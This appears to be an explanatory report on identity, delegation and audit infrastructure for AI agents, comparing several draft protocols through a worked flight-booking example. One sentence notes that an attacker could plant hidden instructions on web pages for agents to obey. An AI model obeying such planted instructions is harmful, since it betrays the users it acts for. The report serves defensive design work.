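# Should identity and accountability infrastructure for AI agents be an open protocol?

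## What identity and accountability mean for an AI agent, and what "open" means

An AI agent is software, driven by an AI model, that takes actions for someone, such as browsing websites, buying things, or calling on other software to do part of a job. Identity infrastructure for agents means the technical systems that let a website or company find out who is behind an agent and what authority it has. Accountability infrastructure lets people establish afterwards what the agent did and who should answer for it. Engineers, companies and governments disagree about who should control these systems. One option is an open protocol, a published specification that anyone may implement without permission or fee and that outsiders can help to change.

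Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) give an example of the problem in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's core protocols. A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket they cannot cancel.

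She wants a refund, but it is unclear who owes it. Her own agent may have dropped the word "cheap" when it passed the request on. The agency's agent may have ignored the word, or the airline's agent may have sold something other than what the agency's agent ordered. Even if each company searches its own logs and every log is accurate, she may be unable to tell where the request went wrong, because nothing links the entries in one log to those in the next. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF to form a working group on this gap.

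The story raises four questions: which software is this, who runs it, who does it act for, and what did it do? Answering one rarely answers the others.

The airline has to know that the software contacting it is the agency's agent and not a program imitating it, and such imitation happens on a large scale. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an online marketplace where software trying out stolen passwords made 414,210 visits under the names of AI agents. It also describes a genuine agent that passed for a desktop browser. Network addresses are of little help in identifying an agent. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company DataDome traced 99.3% of a sample of requests from Muse, Meta's personal agent, to cloud and content-delivery infrastructure, and many unrelated programs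 run on the same kind of infrastructure.

A site may know which software an agent uses without knowing its operator, the person or company that runs the agent and could have to answer for it. Many companies can run copies of the same product, and a refund has to come from a person or company. The flight booking probably involves three operators, including the user if she runs her agent on her own computer.

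The user is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. An airline may know that a booking agency runs the agent it is dealing with, but not know whether a customer authorised this booking or what she agreed to pay. To find out, it needs the delegation chain, which records who passed authority to whom, from the user through each agent to the final action. In the design that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, when one agent calls another, the second receives only a narrowed authority, so a limit the user set should still apply to the last agent in the chain.

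Audit records document the agents' actions in signed entries of what someone asked for, authorised or did. Without them, the user could know who all three operators are and still have no case against any of them. A perfect record that names only "agent-42" doesn't help her either, because it doesn't identify anyone she could bill.

The relying party is the website, service or other agent that must decide whether to trust an agent's claims. When the agency's agent contacts the airline, the airline is the relying party. An identifier is a name that picks out one agent or operator, such as a web address or a registry number. Anyone can copy an identifier, so a careful relying party also needs a credential, which is a signed statement about the agent or its operator that the relying party can check. For example, the agency might sign a statement that a certain cryptographic key belongs to its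 booking agent, and the agent would then use that key to sign its requests.

### An ID for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, would attach an ID to each running instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it, rather than to the product as a whole. Its reason is that two sessions of the same product can behave quite differently, because the users gave different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID would hold an identifier and some attributes, such as safety documentation, a list of past incidents, or links to any other instances that this one created.

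A relying party that receives such an ID needs to know that it arrived unaltered, that its claimed author issued it, and that it belongs to the instance presenting it. Chan and colleagues thought that existing cryptographic tools could be adapted to verify all three. The relying party must also trust the ID's author, but they set that condition aside, partly because the social questions were too complex for the paper. Much of the dispute over open protocols is about this trust. Every chain of checks ends at a root of trust, a party or key that the relying party accepts without further proof, and somebody has to choose that root.

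The uses they describe are hypothetical. In one, an agent that gathers recommendations for its user malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. A forum can cut off the agent's access, but the agent then carries on at the next site. With a shared ID, several forums can report the same instance to the deployer (their word for an organisation that runs AI systems for users), which can then shut down that one agent.

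In another case, a fraudster's agent creates sub-agents, perhaps through several deployers, and has each one make scam phone calls. The sub-agents' IDs link back to the original agent, and investigators follow the links to the fraudster. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could often trace the calls through internet providers anyway, so the ID might only save time, and that a fraudster could run agents without IDs. They reply that the telephone service could demand an ID before connecting a call. That moves the burden from the agent to the relying party (here, the telephone service), and it works only if relying parties are willing to turn customers away.

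*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats IDs as one part of "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape its interactions with others. The paper compares this infrastructure to traffic lights rather than driver training. IDs would work alongside certification, which provides checkable claims about how an agent behaves, and "identity binding", which ties an agent or its actions to a legal person. The paper models binding on car number plates, which don't show passers-by the driver's name but can be linked to it through a registry. An intermediary could similarly hold an operator's or user's identity and release it only when the law requires. The paper claims two main benefits for IDs besides carrying certificates: investigators could connect incidents across platforms, and a service could act against one harmful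 agent without affecting others.

They also admit that the same features help attackers. Someone can steal an ID and act under it. If logs of an ID's activity leak, an attacker can learn which agents belong to valuable targets and which websites they visit, then plant hidden instructions on those pages for the agents to obey. Certification also has a poor precedent. Chan and colleagues cite research on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, which found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. The 2024 paper had already raised the possibility that governments would force deployers to reveal who was behind an ID. It recommended only limited experiments, in settings such as large payments or contact with members of the public, and said that agents without an ID should still have access to services, at a slower rate if necessary.

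Neither paper tested a working system. The papers give good reasons for wanting to distinguish one agent from others, but weaker reasons for thinking that people who mean harm would cooperate.

### How much agent traffic there is

Estimates of how much web traffic is automated depend on whose network is measured. Le Hegaret (2026), in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, collected figures for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, and warned that they are not directly comparable. Cloudflare, which by its own count carries and filters traffic for more than a fifth of the web, found that more than half of the traffic reaching its customers' sites in 2026 did not come from people. It also counted more than 18 times as many daily requests from AI agents in September 2026 as a year earlier.

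That first figure includes crawlers that copy pages for search engines and AI training. In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, Packer (2026) counted only AI assistants that operate a real browser for a person, and found they made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days. The sample is small, covering a few dozen customers of one detection service, but Packer sells that service and would presumably have preferred a higher figure.

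The traffic is also concentrated. Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of the agent requests that reached sites protected by HUMAN Security in October 2026, according to *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026). But the leaders can change quickly, which is a reason for caution about recognising only those two companies. In HUMAN's June figures, which Le Hegaret reproduces, Perplexity's browser Comet led with 47.6%. By October its share was 3.6%, so an identity system built around the June leaders would have been out of date within four months.

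Few of these agents identify themselves in a way that a site can check. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, found no verified disclosure of identity in 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions it observed between July and September 2026. Arkose has a commercial interest in the problem, and its data come from its own customers in banking, gaming, technology and travel. Still, the figure would have to be far too high for verifiable self-identification to be normal practice.

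### Six meanings of "open"

People who call an identity system open may mean any of six properties, and a system can have some without the others.

1. The specification is public. Anyone can read how the system works without signing a contract.
2. Nobody has to pay or ask permission to build it. This does not follow from publication, because a public document can describe a method that somebody has patented.
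3. Change control is open. Change control is the power to decide what the next version of the specification says, and here outsiders can propose changes and object to them through a known process.
4. Several independent implementations exist, by teams that worked from the specification and whose products work together. Where only one program exists, its quirks become the real standard whatever the document says.
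5. No single company controls the registry, the list of identifiers or keys that count as recognised. Whoever keeps it can add entries and remove them.
6. Users and operators can move their data. An operator that changes provider keeps its identifiers, its history and its records.

Signing in to other companies' websites with a Google account relies on a public specification but a closed registry. Chan and colleagues mention this kind of sign-in as something that identity binding for agents could extend. The underlying protocols, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, are public documents, and many firms besides Google have built on them. But Google alone keeps the list of Google accounts and decides which websites may accept them through its service. If it closes an account or refuses a website, no standards body can reverse the decision.

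Agents could end up with the same arrangement. An operator could implement a public protocol correctly and still have its agents turned away by websites because its key is missing from a list that a competitor keeps. Publishing the protocol does not alone prevent this. In the draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz, for instance, an agent's identifier belongs to a "trust domain", roughly the set of systems under one authority. The flight booking would probably cross three such domains, and a common message format does not require the airline to accept the agency's claims about its own agents.

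Control over a registry can be useful, because a relying party that wants protection from fraud wants somebody to be able to remove entries. It learns little about an agent from a registry that admits everyone and removes no one. The harder questions are who should hold that power and what an operator can do when the holder uses it badly.

There are four positions on this question, and they can be combined. For example, a law could require a protocol written by a standards body and leave a company to keep the registry. Supporters of an open protocol want a neutral body to maintain one specification, so that no operator needs a rival's permission to have its agents recognised. Others would leave identification to the companies that already run agents, hold user accounts or filter web traffic, arguing that they can build a system quickly and shut out offenders. Advocates of public control want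 the state to issue identities, or at least require them, because only the state can bind operators who don't want to take part. Opponents of any duty to identify would let agents stay anonymous and have websites judge them by their conduct, because a system that can identify every agent can also expose the people who use them.

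## How an agent proves who runs it and for whom it acts

The systems proposed for identifying agents rely on public-key signatures, regardless of who would control those systems. An operator generates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Software uses the private key to compute a signature, a short string of characters, from a message, and anyone with the public key can test whether the signature matches the message. The test fails if even one character of the message changes, and the public key can't be used to produce new signatures. A valid signature therefore shows that somebody who held the private key signed exactly this message. It doesn't show who that was, and a copy of a signed message also passes the test.

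### Web Bot Auth: signing each request

Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard by which automated clients sign their web requests so that sites can check who sent them. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version, an IETF working draft that may still change. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

Any program that requests a web page sends lines of text, called headers, with its request. Web Bot Auth adds three. Signature-Agent gives the web address where the operator publishes its public keys. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the times the signature was made and expires, and a fingerprint of the key. Signature contains the signature.

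Suppose the booking agency's agent asks the airline for fares at 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026. Its request might look like this, with the fingerprint and signature shortened and the longest header split over three lines:

```
GET /fares?from=LIS&to=OSL HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; AgencyBooker/2.1)
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agency.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
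    ;created=1796464800;expires=1796465100
    ;keyid="q7Xw...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Zk9t...:
```

The label "sig1" ties the three headers together. The two times are in seconds from the start of 1970, so this signature is valid from 10:00 to 10:05. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. The signature must cover either the site's name, which the format calls "@authority", or the full address of the page, so that a signature made for the airline won't work at a bank. It must also cover the Signature-Agent line, or somebody could swap in a different address in transit.

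The airline's server, or a company that filters traffic for it, then checks the request:

1. It reads the three headers and looks for the tag "web-bot-auth", because the same signature format has other uses.
2. It compares the two times with its own clock.
3. It looks for a key with this fingerprint among those it has already fetched from agency.example. If it has none, it downloads the agency's list of keys over an encrypted connection from a fixed location on that site, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, and picks the key that matches.
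4. It rebuilds the text that the agent should have signed, using the request as it arrived. Here that text consists of the name airline.example, the address https://agency.example, and the contents of Signature-Input.
5. It uses the public key to test the signature against that text.

If the fifth step succeeds, the airline knows that the request came from someone holding a key that agency.example publishes. If it fails, the request is invalid. If the airline cannot reach the agency's key list, Meunier and Major want it to treat the request as unverified, which is a separate result and is not evidence against the sender.

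In the third step, the airline has to look up the key and the address as a pair. If it had once fetched a key from scam.example and filed it under its fingerprint alone, the scammer could sign with that key and write agency.example in the Signature-Agent header. The airline would find the key on file, the signature would verify, and the agency would get the blame. The agency could not prevent this, because the airline would not have checked the agency's key list.

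At a working group meeting in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland raised the related worry that anyone can put anyone else's public key on their own website, according to minutes published by the IETF (2025). Others at the meeting asked the proposers to define the problem before going further, and one participant expected the whole scheme to do more harm than good. The 2026 draft partly addresses Hoyland's point. A scammer who republishes the agency's key still can't sign with it, and the agency's own signatures name the agency's address. Meunier and Major also recommend, but do not require, that a key list carry a signature from each key on it, to show that its publisher holds the private keys.

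#### What a copied name gets you

Sites have long recognised automated visitors by the User-Agent header, where a program can give any name it likes. The password-testing software that visited a marketplace under the names of AI agents would have failed a signature check, because it would have needed the private key of each company it imitated. Signatures also let honest agents identify themselves while presenting as ordinary browsers, which some do so that pages display properly.

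But the check only catches impostors that try to pass it. A program posing as a person using Chrome sends no signature, and neither does a real person using Chrome. Meunier and Major state explicitly that a missing signature gives a site no information. The site may respond to an unsigned request by asking for a signature, but most human visitors could not provide one.

A valid signature leads only to a web address. Meunier and Major leave it to the site to determine who operates the agent, whether it is benign and whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad record can drop one address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

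#### Copied signatures and stolen keys

The draft permits the sample request's signature to cover the airline's name but not the page or the type of request. Until 10:05, anyone who gets a copy of the signature can attach it to a different request to the airline, such as a booking or a cancellation. Engineers call this a replay. Encryption keeps outsiders on the network from seeing the signature, but it may still leak through an intermediary or a badly kept log.

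The agent can make the signature valid for fewer requests by also signing the page address and the type of request. It can also include a number that it uses only once, so the site can refuse any number it has seen before. But all of a large site's servers would have to share the list of used numbers.

Even then, the signature doesn't cover the body of the request, where a booking form would carry the passenger's name and the fare, unless the agent adds a digest of the body and signs that too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. The digest matters for the flight booking because, without it, the agency's signature cannot prove whether its agent ordered economy or business class.

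A stolen private key is worse than a copied signature because the thief can sign whatever they like. The agency can respond by removing the key from its list and publishing a new one, but each site keeps its own copy of the list and will accept the old key until that copy expires. In the draft's sample list, copies last a day. If the airline refreshed its copy at 11:59 a.m. and the agency removed the key at noon, the airline would still accept the thief's signatures as the agency's until 11:59 the next morning.

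The protocol gives the agency no way to tell every site at once that a key is no longer valid. Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only defence that works faster. Short lifetimes limit the use of a copied signature, but a thief who has the key can make new signatures with current times. The agency would have to telephone or email the sites it deals with, and a site's quickest response would be to block all of agency.example, including its genuine agents. The agency could also let copies of its list expire after a few minutes, but it would then receive many more requests for the list. A day's exposure may be tolerable for a search crawler, but a bank probably would not accept it for payments.

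Routine key changes cause no such trouble. The identifier is the web address, not the key, so the agency can publish the new key beside the old one for a while, then remove the old one, and sites will continue to recognise the agency. The drawback is that Web Bot Auth will identify whoever controls agency.example next year as the agency. The key list will not show who signed what before the change, because it should contain only keys in current use.

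### DNSid: an owner's record and a history

Two proposals build on domain names to make an agent's identity last longer. Domain names already come with registered holders, contracts and dispute procedures. The domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory for these names, can hold short text records as well as network addresses. In *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, Ihsanullah (2026) proposes giving each agent its own domain name, such as booker.agency.example, and publishing a record under it.

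The record names the domain of the agent's owner, the party that answers for the agent and can revoke it. The owner will usually be the operator. The record also gives web addresses for the owner's public key, the agent's public key, the agent's current status, and a log of the agent's history. The owner signs the record. The owner's public key must be hosted on the owner's own domain, so a fraudster cannot name the agency as owner and supply their own key.

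If only the owner's signature were required, a company could claim someone else's agent. DNSid therefore requires the first entry in the log, called issuance, to be signed with both the owner's key and the agent's key. To find out who is responsible for the agent, a relying party checks the record, fetches the issuance entry, verifies both signatures, and uses the status page to see whether the agent is still active.

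The agent's key and its owner's key have to be different. When the agent gets a new key, its old key signs a log entry introducing the new one, so anyone can follow the entries back to issuance and see that it is the same agent. Ihsanullah leaves the replacement of owner keys to a later specification, and until then a relying party may treat an agent whose owner has changed keys as a new agent.

Key rotation can also help a thief. Someone who steals the agent's key can use it to introduce a key of their own, and the log entry will look normal. The owner can then revoke the agent with the owner's key, which the thief doesn't have. The revocation takes effect at each relying party when it next checks the status page. DNSid requires this check before any new dealing with the agent, though a relying party may decide how old an answer it will accept. This is a real advance on Web Bot Auth, but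 revocation is final. The agency would have to register a replacement, which would start without the old agent's history or standing.

If agency.example lapses, the status page and the keys go offline, and relying parties must stop reporting the agent as verified. A stranger who then buys the domain can publish a new record with new keys but cannot continue the old agent's history without the old agent's key. An auditor who finds the old log can still establish that the agency was accountable for the agent in December 2026. The auditor could not establish this from DNS alone, because it shows only a domain's current state.

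An ordinary sale of the business is harder to trace. Ihsanullah also leaves the transfer of an agent to a new owner for later. If the seller hands over the private keys with the domain, nothing in the record or the log has to change, even though a different company now answers for the agent. The log links the agent only to a domain. Establishing which company held that domain on a given date still requires the registrar's files, which may take legal process to open. Ihsanullah presents this as a privacy feature, and it does hide the company's identity from casual observers.

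DNSid also isn't ready to work across companies. Its checks depend on the log, but Ihsanullah doesn't specify one, so two companies can verify each other's agents only if they have separately agreed on a log format. He works for Identity Digital, which runs domain registries, and recommends a separately registered domain for each agent as the strongest arrangement. The company would presumably benefit from the extra registrations, though DNSid also works with names under a domain that the operator already has.

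### Agent Name Service: a registrar for agents

The Agent Name Service (ANS) puts a third party, called a Registration Authority, between the agent and those who check it (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*). To register, the operator proves control of a domain by adding a value chosen by the authority to the domain's DNS records or website. The authority then ensures that the agent has two certificates, credentials that bind a name to a public key. One is the ordinary kind that secures websites. The other names the agent and its software version, as in `ans://v1.5.0.support.example.com`. The authority enters the registration in a transparency log, an append-only list whose past entries nobody can change without detection.

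The version number addresses a problem that the other schemes don't, which is that a supplier could quietly replace the model behind an agent after it passes a security audit. ANS requires a new version and a new certificate for every software change, so a relying party can see that the audited version is no longer the one on offer. This relies on the supplier to declare the change. The log proves which version the supplier registered and when, but Courtney and colleagues leave proof of what is actually running to future work.

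An agent's keys and certificates can change while its domain name stays the same, and the log links each version to the one before it, so a scoring service can combine the agent's record across versions. If the domain lapses and the authority repeatedly fails to confirm control of it, the authority revokes the agent's registrations. It must also revoke them when it detects that the domain has changed hands. The authority can detect this when it repeats the domain test at each renewal or new version, when a service monitoring the registrar's public data finds a change, or when a new operator tries to register the same name.

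In a sample entry in the draft, a registration lasts seven months, so the renewal test alone could miss a sale for that long. The monitor is supposed to detect changes to DNS records within 24 hours. Until someone notices the sale, the seller still holds a working certificate for a name it no longer owns. Once the authority revokes the certificate, the target is to publish the revocation within five minutes. Ranjbar proposes doing without a registration authority and putting the agent's key directly into cryptographically signed DNS records. The holder could then withdraw the key worldwide in the time it takes stored DNS answers to expire.

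Courtney and colleagues motivate their design with a payment agent that must decide whether to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a domain resembling the supplier's and obtained a valid website certificate for it. But the minimum ANS registration requires control of a domain, which the attacker has, so they could register the false agent properly and pass every check. Optional extras, such as a code from the international register of legal entities, would help if the payment agent required one and knew which to expect. Knowing the supplier's real domain name would also help, but then an ordinary website certificate would provide much of the protection without ANS.

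Relying parties also have to trust more people under ANS, because they must install the root certificate of the authority's private certificate issuer. Courtney and colleagues concede that an authority and a log operator acting together could forge entries. They propose publishing summaries of the log on an outside ledger and eventually having several competing authorities. DNSid avoids this dependence because owners sign for themselves, but then nobody is responsible for noticing when a domain is sold.

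In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it intended to launch ANS as a project, and it has since done so. The project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the specifications as drafts and leaves decisions about what an agent may do to the applications that use them.

### Tokens that carry the user's authority

None of these three schemes shows the airline whether a traveller authorised the booking. Web Bot Auth allows two parties, such as an agent and the remote browser it uses, to sign the same request, but Meunier and Major warn that the signatures show only that one party forwarded the other's request. They don't show that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. Courtney and colleagues send the user's authority separately, in a delegation token.

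Such tokens usually come from OAuth, the family of protocols that lets a service use part of someone's account without having their password. An authorisation server issues a token, a credential stating what its bearer may do, and the bearer shows it to the relying party. OAuth token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. The traveller's assistant passes her token to the agency's agent. The agency's agent presents it to an authorisation server together with a token of its own, and gets back a new token for use at the airline. Leaving out expiry times and the signature, it might contain this:

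```
{
  "iss": "https://login.agency.example",
  "aud": "https://airline.example",
  "sub": "traveller-381",
  "scope": "book-economy",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agency-booker",
    "act": { "sub": "traveller-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The first two lines identify the token's issuer and intended recipient. The "sub" line names the user, and "scope" limits what the bearer may do. The "act" entry, short for actor, names the agent now using the token, and another "act" inside it names the previous agent. A third agent would add a third layer. The nested entries form a simple but weak delegation chain. Under the standard, a relying party should base its decision on the user and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The airline also has only the issuer's assurance that the list is complete.

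#### Authority that only shrinks

When agents hire other agents, each should pass on no more authority than it received. If the traveller allows her assistant to spend €200 on an economy ticket, the assistant can authorize the agency to spend €150, but the agency should not be able to raise that to €900 and business class. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing tokens do not let outsiders check this. The sample token shows the final scope but not the scope the assistant received or passed on, so the airline cannot tell whether the agency's server widened it. Often, only the issuer's own policy enforces the rule.

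One remedy is to record every delegation in the token. In *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki (2026) propose a chain of delegation events that a recipient can verify cryptographically, so that no agent can gain privileges along the way. Reece adds that the recipient should be able to confirm that no intermediary has substituted a different user.

Narrowing the agent's powers is not enough if the airline ignores whose booking is being cancelled. If the agency's agent has general permission to cancel tickets, someone could trick it into cancelling a stranger's. Giving the agent all of the traveller's own rights would prevent that, but anyone who hijacked the agent would then have those rights too. Reece would have the relying party proceed only if this agent may cancel tickets and this user may cancel this ticket. Large payments and other serious actions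 would also require a person's fresh approval for that exact action, and no agent further down the chain could remove that requirement.

These safeguards have two gaps. First, they can't enforce a limit that was never written into the token. If the traveller's assistant dropped the word "cheap" and asked for authority to buy any ticket, every later step could obey the rule and she would still end up in business class. Second, they don't restrict an agent that doesn't use the token. An agent working in the traveller's own browser, where she is already logged in to the airline, has full access to her account. Reece acknowledges that a valid delegation chain proves nothing about actions taken this way, and leaves the problem to the designers of agents and websites.

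#### Judging a stranger's authority

Proving an agent's authority is hardest when that authority comes from another organisation. Token exchange works well inside one company, or between companies that have agreed to accept each other's tokens. The IETF's *AuthZ Sharing for Agents* (2026) identifies this assumption of existing trust as the obstacle, since an agent may pass through several organisations in a single task. An airline can sign an agreement with a large booking agency, but not with every company whose assistant might contact it.

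Reece divides the problem in two. The airline first needs the stranger's public keys. This is an engineering problem, because the stranger can publish them where anyone can look, much as Web Bot Auth does. The airline then needs to know that the keys belong to the organisation the stranger claims to represent. No protocol can establish that at the first meeting, so either somebody has to vouch for the stranger or the airline has to risk trusting a false claim. According to Reece, this happens only once, because each later key can be signed with the one before.

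Revocation is difficult here too. If the airline checked every token with the traveller's assistant company, it would learn of a cancelled authority immediately, but every purchase would have to wait for that company's servers, and the company would find out where its users shop. Reece would have the airline decide from information it already holds, with a fixed limit on how old that information may be. With a one-hour limit, an agent could still buy a ticket at 10:55 for a traveller who withdrew her permission at 10:00. A shorter limit protects her better but brings back some of the delay.

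Reece has a stake in the outcome, because a disclosure published by the IETF (2026) in July names Reece as the holder of a patent interest relating to the draft's requirements section. A public specification built to those requirements might not be free to implement. *AuthZ Sharing for Agents* reaches much the same view of token exchange, so the diagnosis doesn't rest on Reece alone.

An airline that wanted to identify an agent's software, operator and user would have to combine several of these mechanisms, and it would still have no record of what the agent did.

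| Question | Web Bot Auth | DNSid | Agent Name Service | OAuth token exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which software is this? | Partly: a web address whose key signed the request | Yes, by the agent's domain name, but not its version | Yes, with the version the operator declared | Partly: the name its issuer gives the current agent |
| Who runs it? | Only as far as a web address | Yes, as far as the owner's domain; the legal name may take further enquiry | Yes, as far as a domain; a legal entity code is optional | Only if the issuer includes it |
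| Who does it act for? | No | No | No, a separate token carries this | Yes, if the relying party trusts the issuer |
| What did it do? | No, though a site may keep the signed requests | No, the log covers keys and status | No, the log covers registrations | No, the token shows what the agent was allowed to do |

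## How an agent's actions are recorded for later checking

Each company in the flight booking logs only its own part, so an investigator would need access to all three logs and would have to match their entries by time and destination. If the agency handled forty requests for Oslo that minute, the investigator could easily match the wrong entries.

Valid credentials alone do not make an agent's actions traceable. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes workflows in which every agent presents a valid identity at every step, yet nobody preserves the link between the final action and the task a person authorised. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. Strata sells identity software, so it has an interest in a low figure.

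*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the link breaks. Agent A hands a task to agent B, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task, so an investigation ends at B. With the same gap, an investigation of the flight booking would end at the agency.

### Four record types and a shared label

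Kühlewind and Birkholz would have each participant record its own part of a task and attach the same label to it. Their architecture, last revised in September 2026, is still a proposal by two individuals, and the IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a meeting on the subject in July. It has four types of record:

- An interaction record holds an instruction, a reply, an approval or a refusal, either between a user and an agent or between two agents.
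- A delegation record shows who gave authority to whom, and with what limits.
- An authorisation transition record shows a change in what an agent may do, such as a new grant or a revocation. By reading these in order, an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.
- An action record shows something that took effect, such as a purchase, as seen by the system where it happened.

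The label is a trace identifier, which each agent passes on with its request, in a web header or inside a token. Every record contains the trace identifier and a parent identifier, which points to the record that led to this one. The participants create these links as they work, so nobody has to match the logs afterwards.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* instead gives responsibility for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that divides work among agents. That may suit a company that hires several suppliers for one project. The flight booking has no such operator, since each company runs its own agent and knows only the companies it deals with directly.

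One company can break a chain of shared labels by dropping them. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on the proposal, asked how delegation chains would join up when one step uses a login cookie or an API key instead of an OAuth token. A header could still carry the trace identifier through that step, but no authorisation server would have confirmed who delegated what.

The records then go to an audit store. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the store to be separate from the agent because an agent's records of its own actions can be useful, but its operator could later deny them, so they aren't proof for a third party. They treat the agent as untrusted and the store as only partly trusted. As a check on both, services such as the airline record each request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reports sending.

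### The flight booking, record by record

Suppose the traveller lets her assistant spend up to €200 on an economy ticket, and all three companies keep records under the trace identifier "flight-7c1". The record of the assistant's instructions to the agency might look like this, in the draft's format with a price limit added:

```
{
  "event_id": "r3",
  "trace_id": "flight-7c1",
  "parent_id": "r2",
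  "timestamp": "2026-12-05T10:00:04Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "traveller-assistant" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "agency-booker" },
  "scope": ["book-economy"],
  "constraints": { "max_price_eur": 150 }
}
```

The whole trail has five records:

| Record | Parent | Type | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | none | Interaction | The traveller's app | She asks for "a cheap flight to Oslo" |
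| r2 | r1 | Authorisation transition | The traveller's app | She allows one economy ticket, up to €200 |
| r3 | r2 | Delegation | The assistant | The agency may book one economy ticket, up to €150 |
| r4 | r3 | Interaction | The agency's agent | It asks the airline for any seat, up to €900 |
| r5 | r4 | Action | The airline | It received an order for any seat, up to €900, and sold a non-cancellable business-class ticket |

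An auditor compares each record with its parent. The limits appear in r1 through r3, and the assistant tightens the price limit along the way. They are missing from r4, so the agency's agent is at fault, and the traveller should ask the agency for her money. The airline's record supports this because it shows that the airline received the same order.

If r3 had allowed any class of ticket, the assistant would instead be at fault for dropping the limit. If r4 and r5 both showed an order for economy, the airline would be at fault for selling the wrong ticket. If a further authorisation transition record showed that the traveller approved a €900 business-class fare at 10:02, she would probably have no claim against anyone.

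The hardest case is a conflict between r4 and r5, where the agency says it ordered economy and the airline says the agency did not. A signed request settles the dispute if the signature covers the order itself. Otherwise, the trail only narrows the dispute to the two companies.

All this depends on how much detail the records contain. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample, an action record names the service and the operation, such as "create_event", but none of the details. A flight booking recorded this way would appear as "book_ticket" whether the seat was in economy or business class. Kühlewind and Birkholz call their field names placeholders, so this is easy to correct, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports a similar omission in an IETF working group's draft on agent identity. The draft's seven mandatory audit fields include the action requested but not details that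 determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email.

### Attestation: evidence of what software was running

A signed record shows whose key signed it, but not whether the agency was running the booking software it advertises or a modified copy that favours expensive tickets. The Agent Name Service has the same gap because it logs the version an operator declares.

Attestation addresses this with evidence about the machine. In the strongest form, hardware stores measurements of the software, usually hashes of its files. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. The hardware signs the measurements, and a verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the approved version. Kühlewind and Birkholz would let an action record include this evidence, the verifier's result, a reference to either, or a note that no evidence exists.

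They also accept much weaker forms of attestation, down to an agent's signed statement about itself. An auditor therefore has to check who made the attestation, because a self-assertion adds little to the signature already on the record.

Hardware evidence can show that the approved program was running when the agency ordered the ticket, but that program may still have a fault. If the program sends its questions to a model on another company's servers, measurements of the agency's machine don't cover that model, so the model's provider would have to supply its own attestation.

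### How a transparency log works

Attestation does not stop the agency from rewriting r4 a month later, when the traveller complains. A transparency log is meant to make such a change detectable. Most such logs arrange hashes in a tree. Here is one for eight records, in which A is the hash of record 1, B the hash of record 2, AB the hash of A and B together, and so on up to a single hash at the top:

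```
                     TOP
              /               \
          ABCD                 EFGH
         /    \               /    \
       AB      CD           EF      GH
      /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
     A    B  C    D       E    F  G    H
     |    |  |    |       |    |  |    |
     1    2  3    4       5    6  7    8
```

Suppose the agency's order is record 8. To prove that the log includes it, the log's operator gives an auditor three hashes: G, EF and ABCD. The auditor then does the following:

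1. Calculate H from record 8.
2. Combine G with H to get GH.
3. Combine EF with GH to get EFGH.
4. Combine ABCD with EFGH, and compare the result with the top hash that the operator has signed.

If they match, record 8 is in the log exactly as the auditor sees it, and the auditor did not need the other seven records to check this. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so eight records need three hashes (2³ = 8) and a million need about twenty (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

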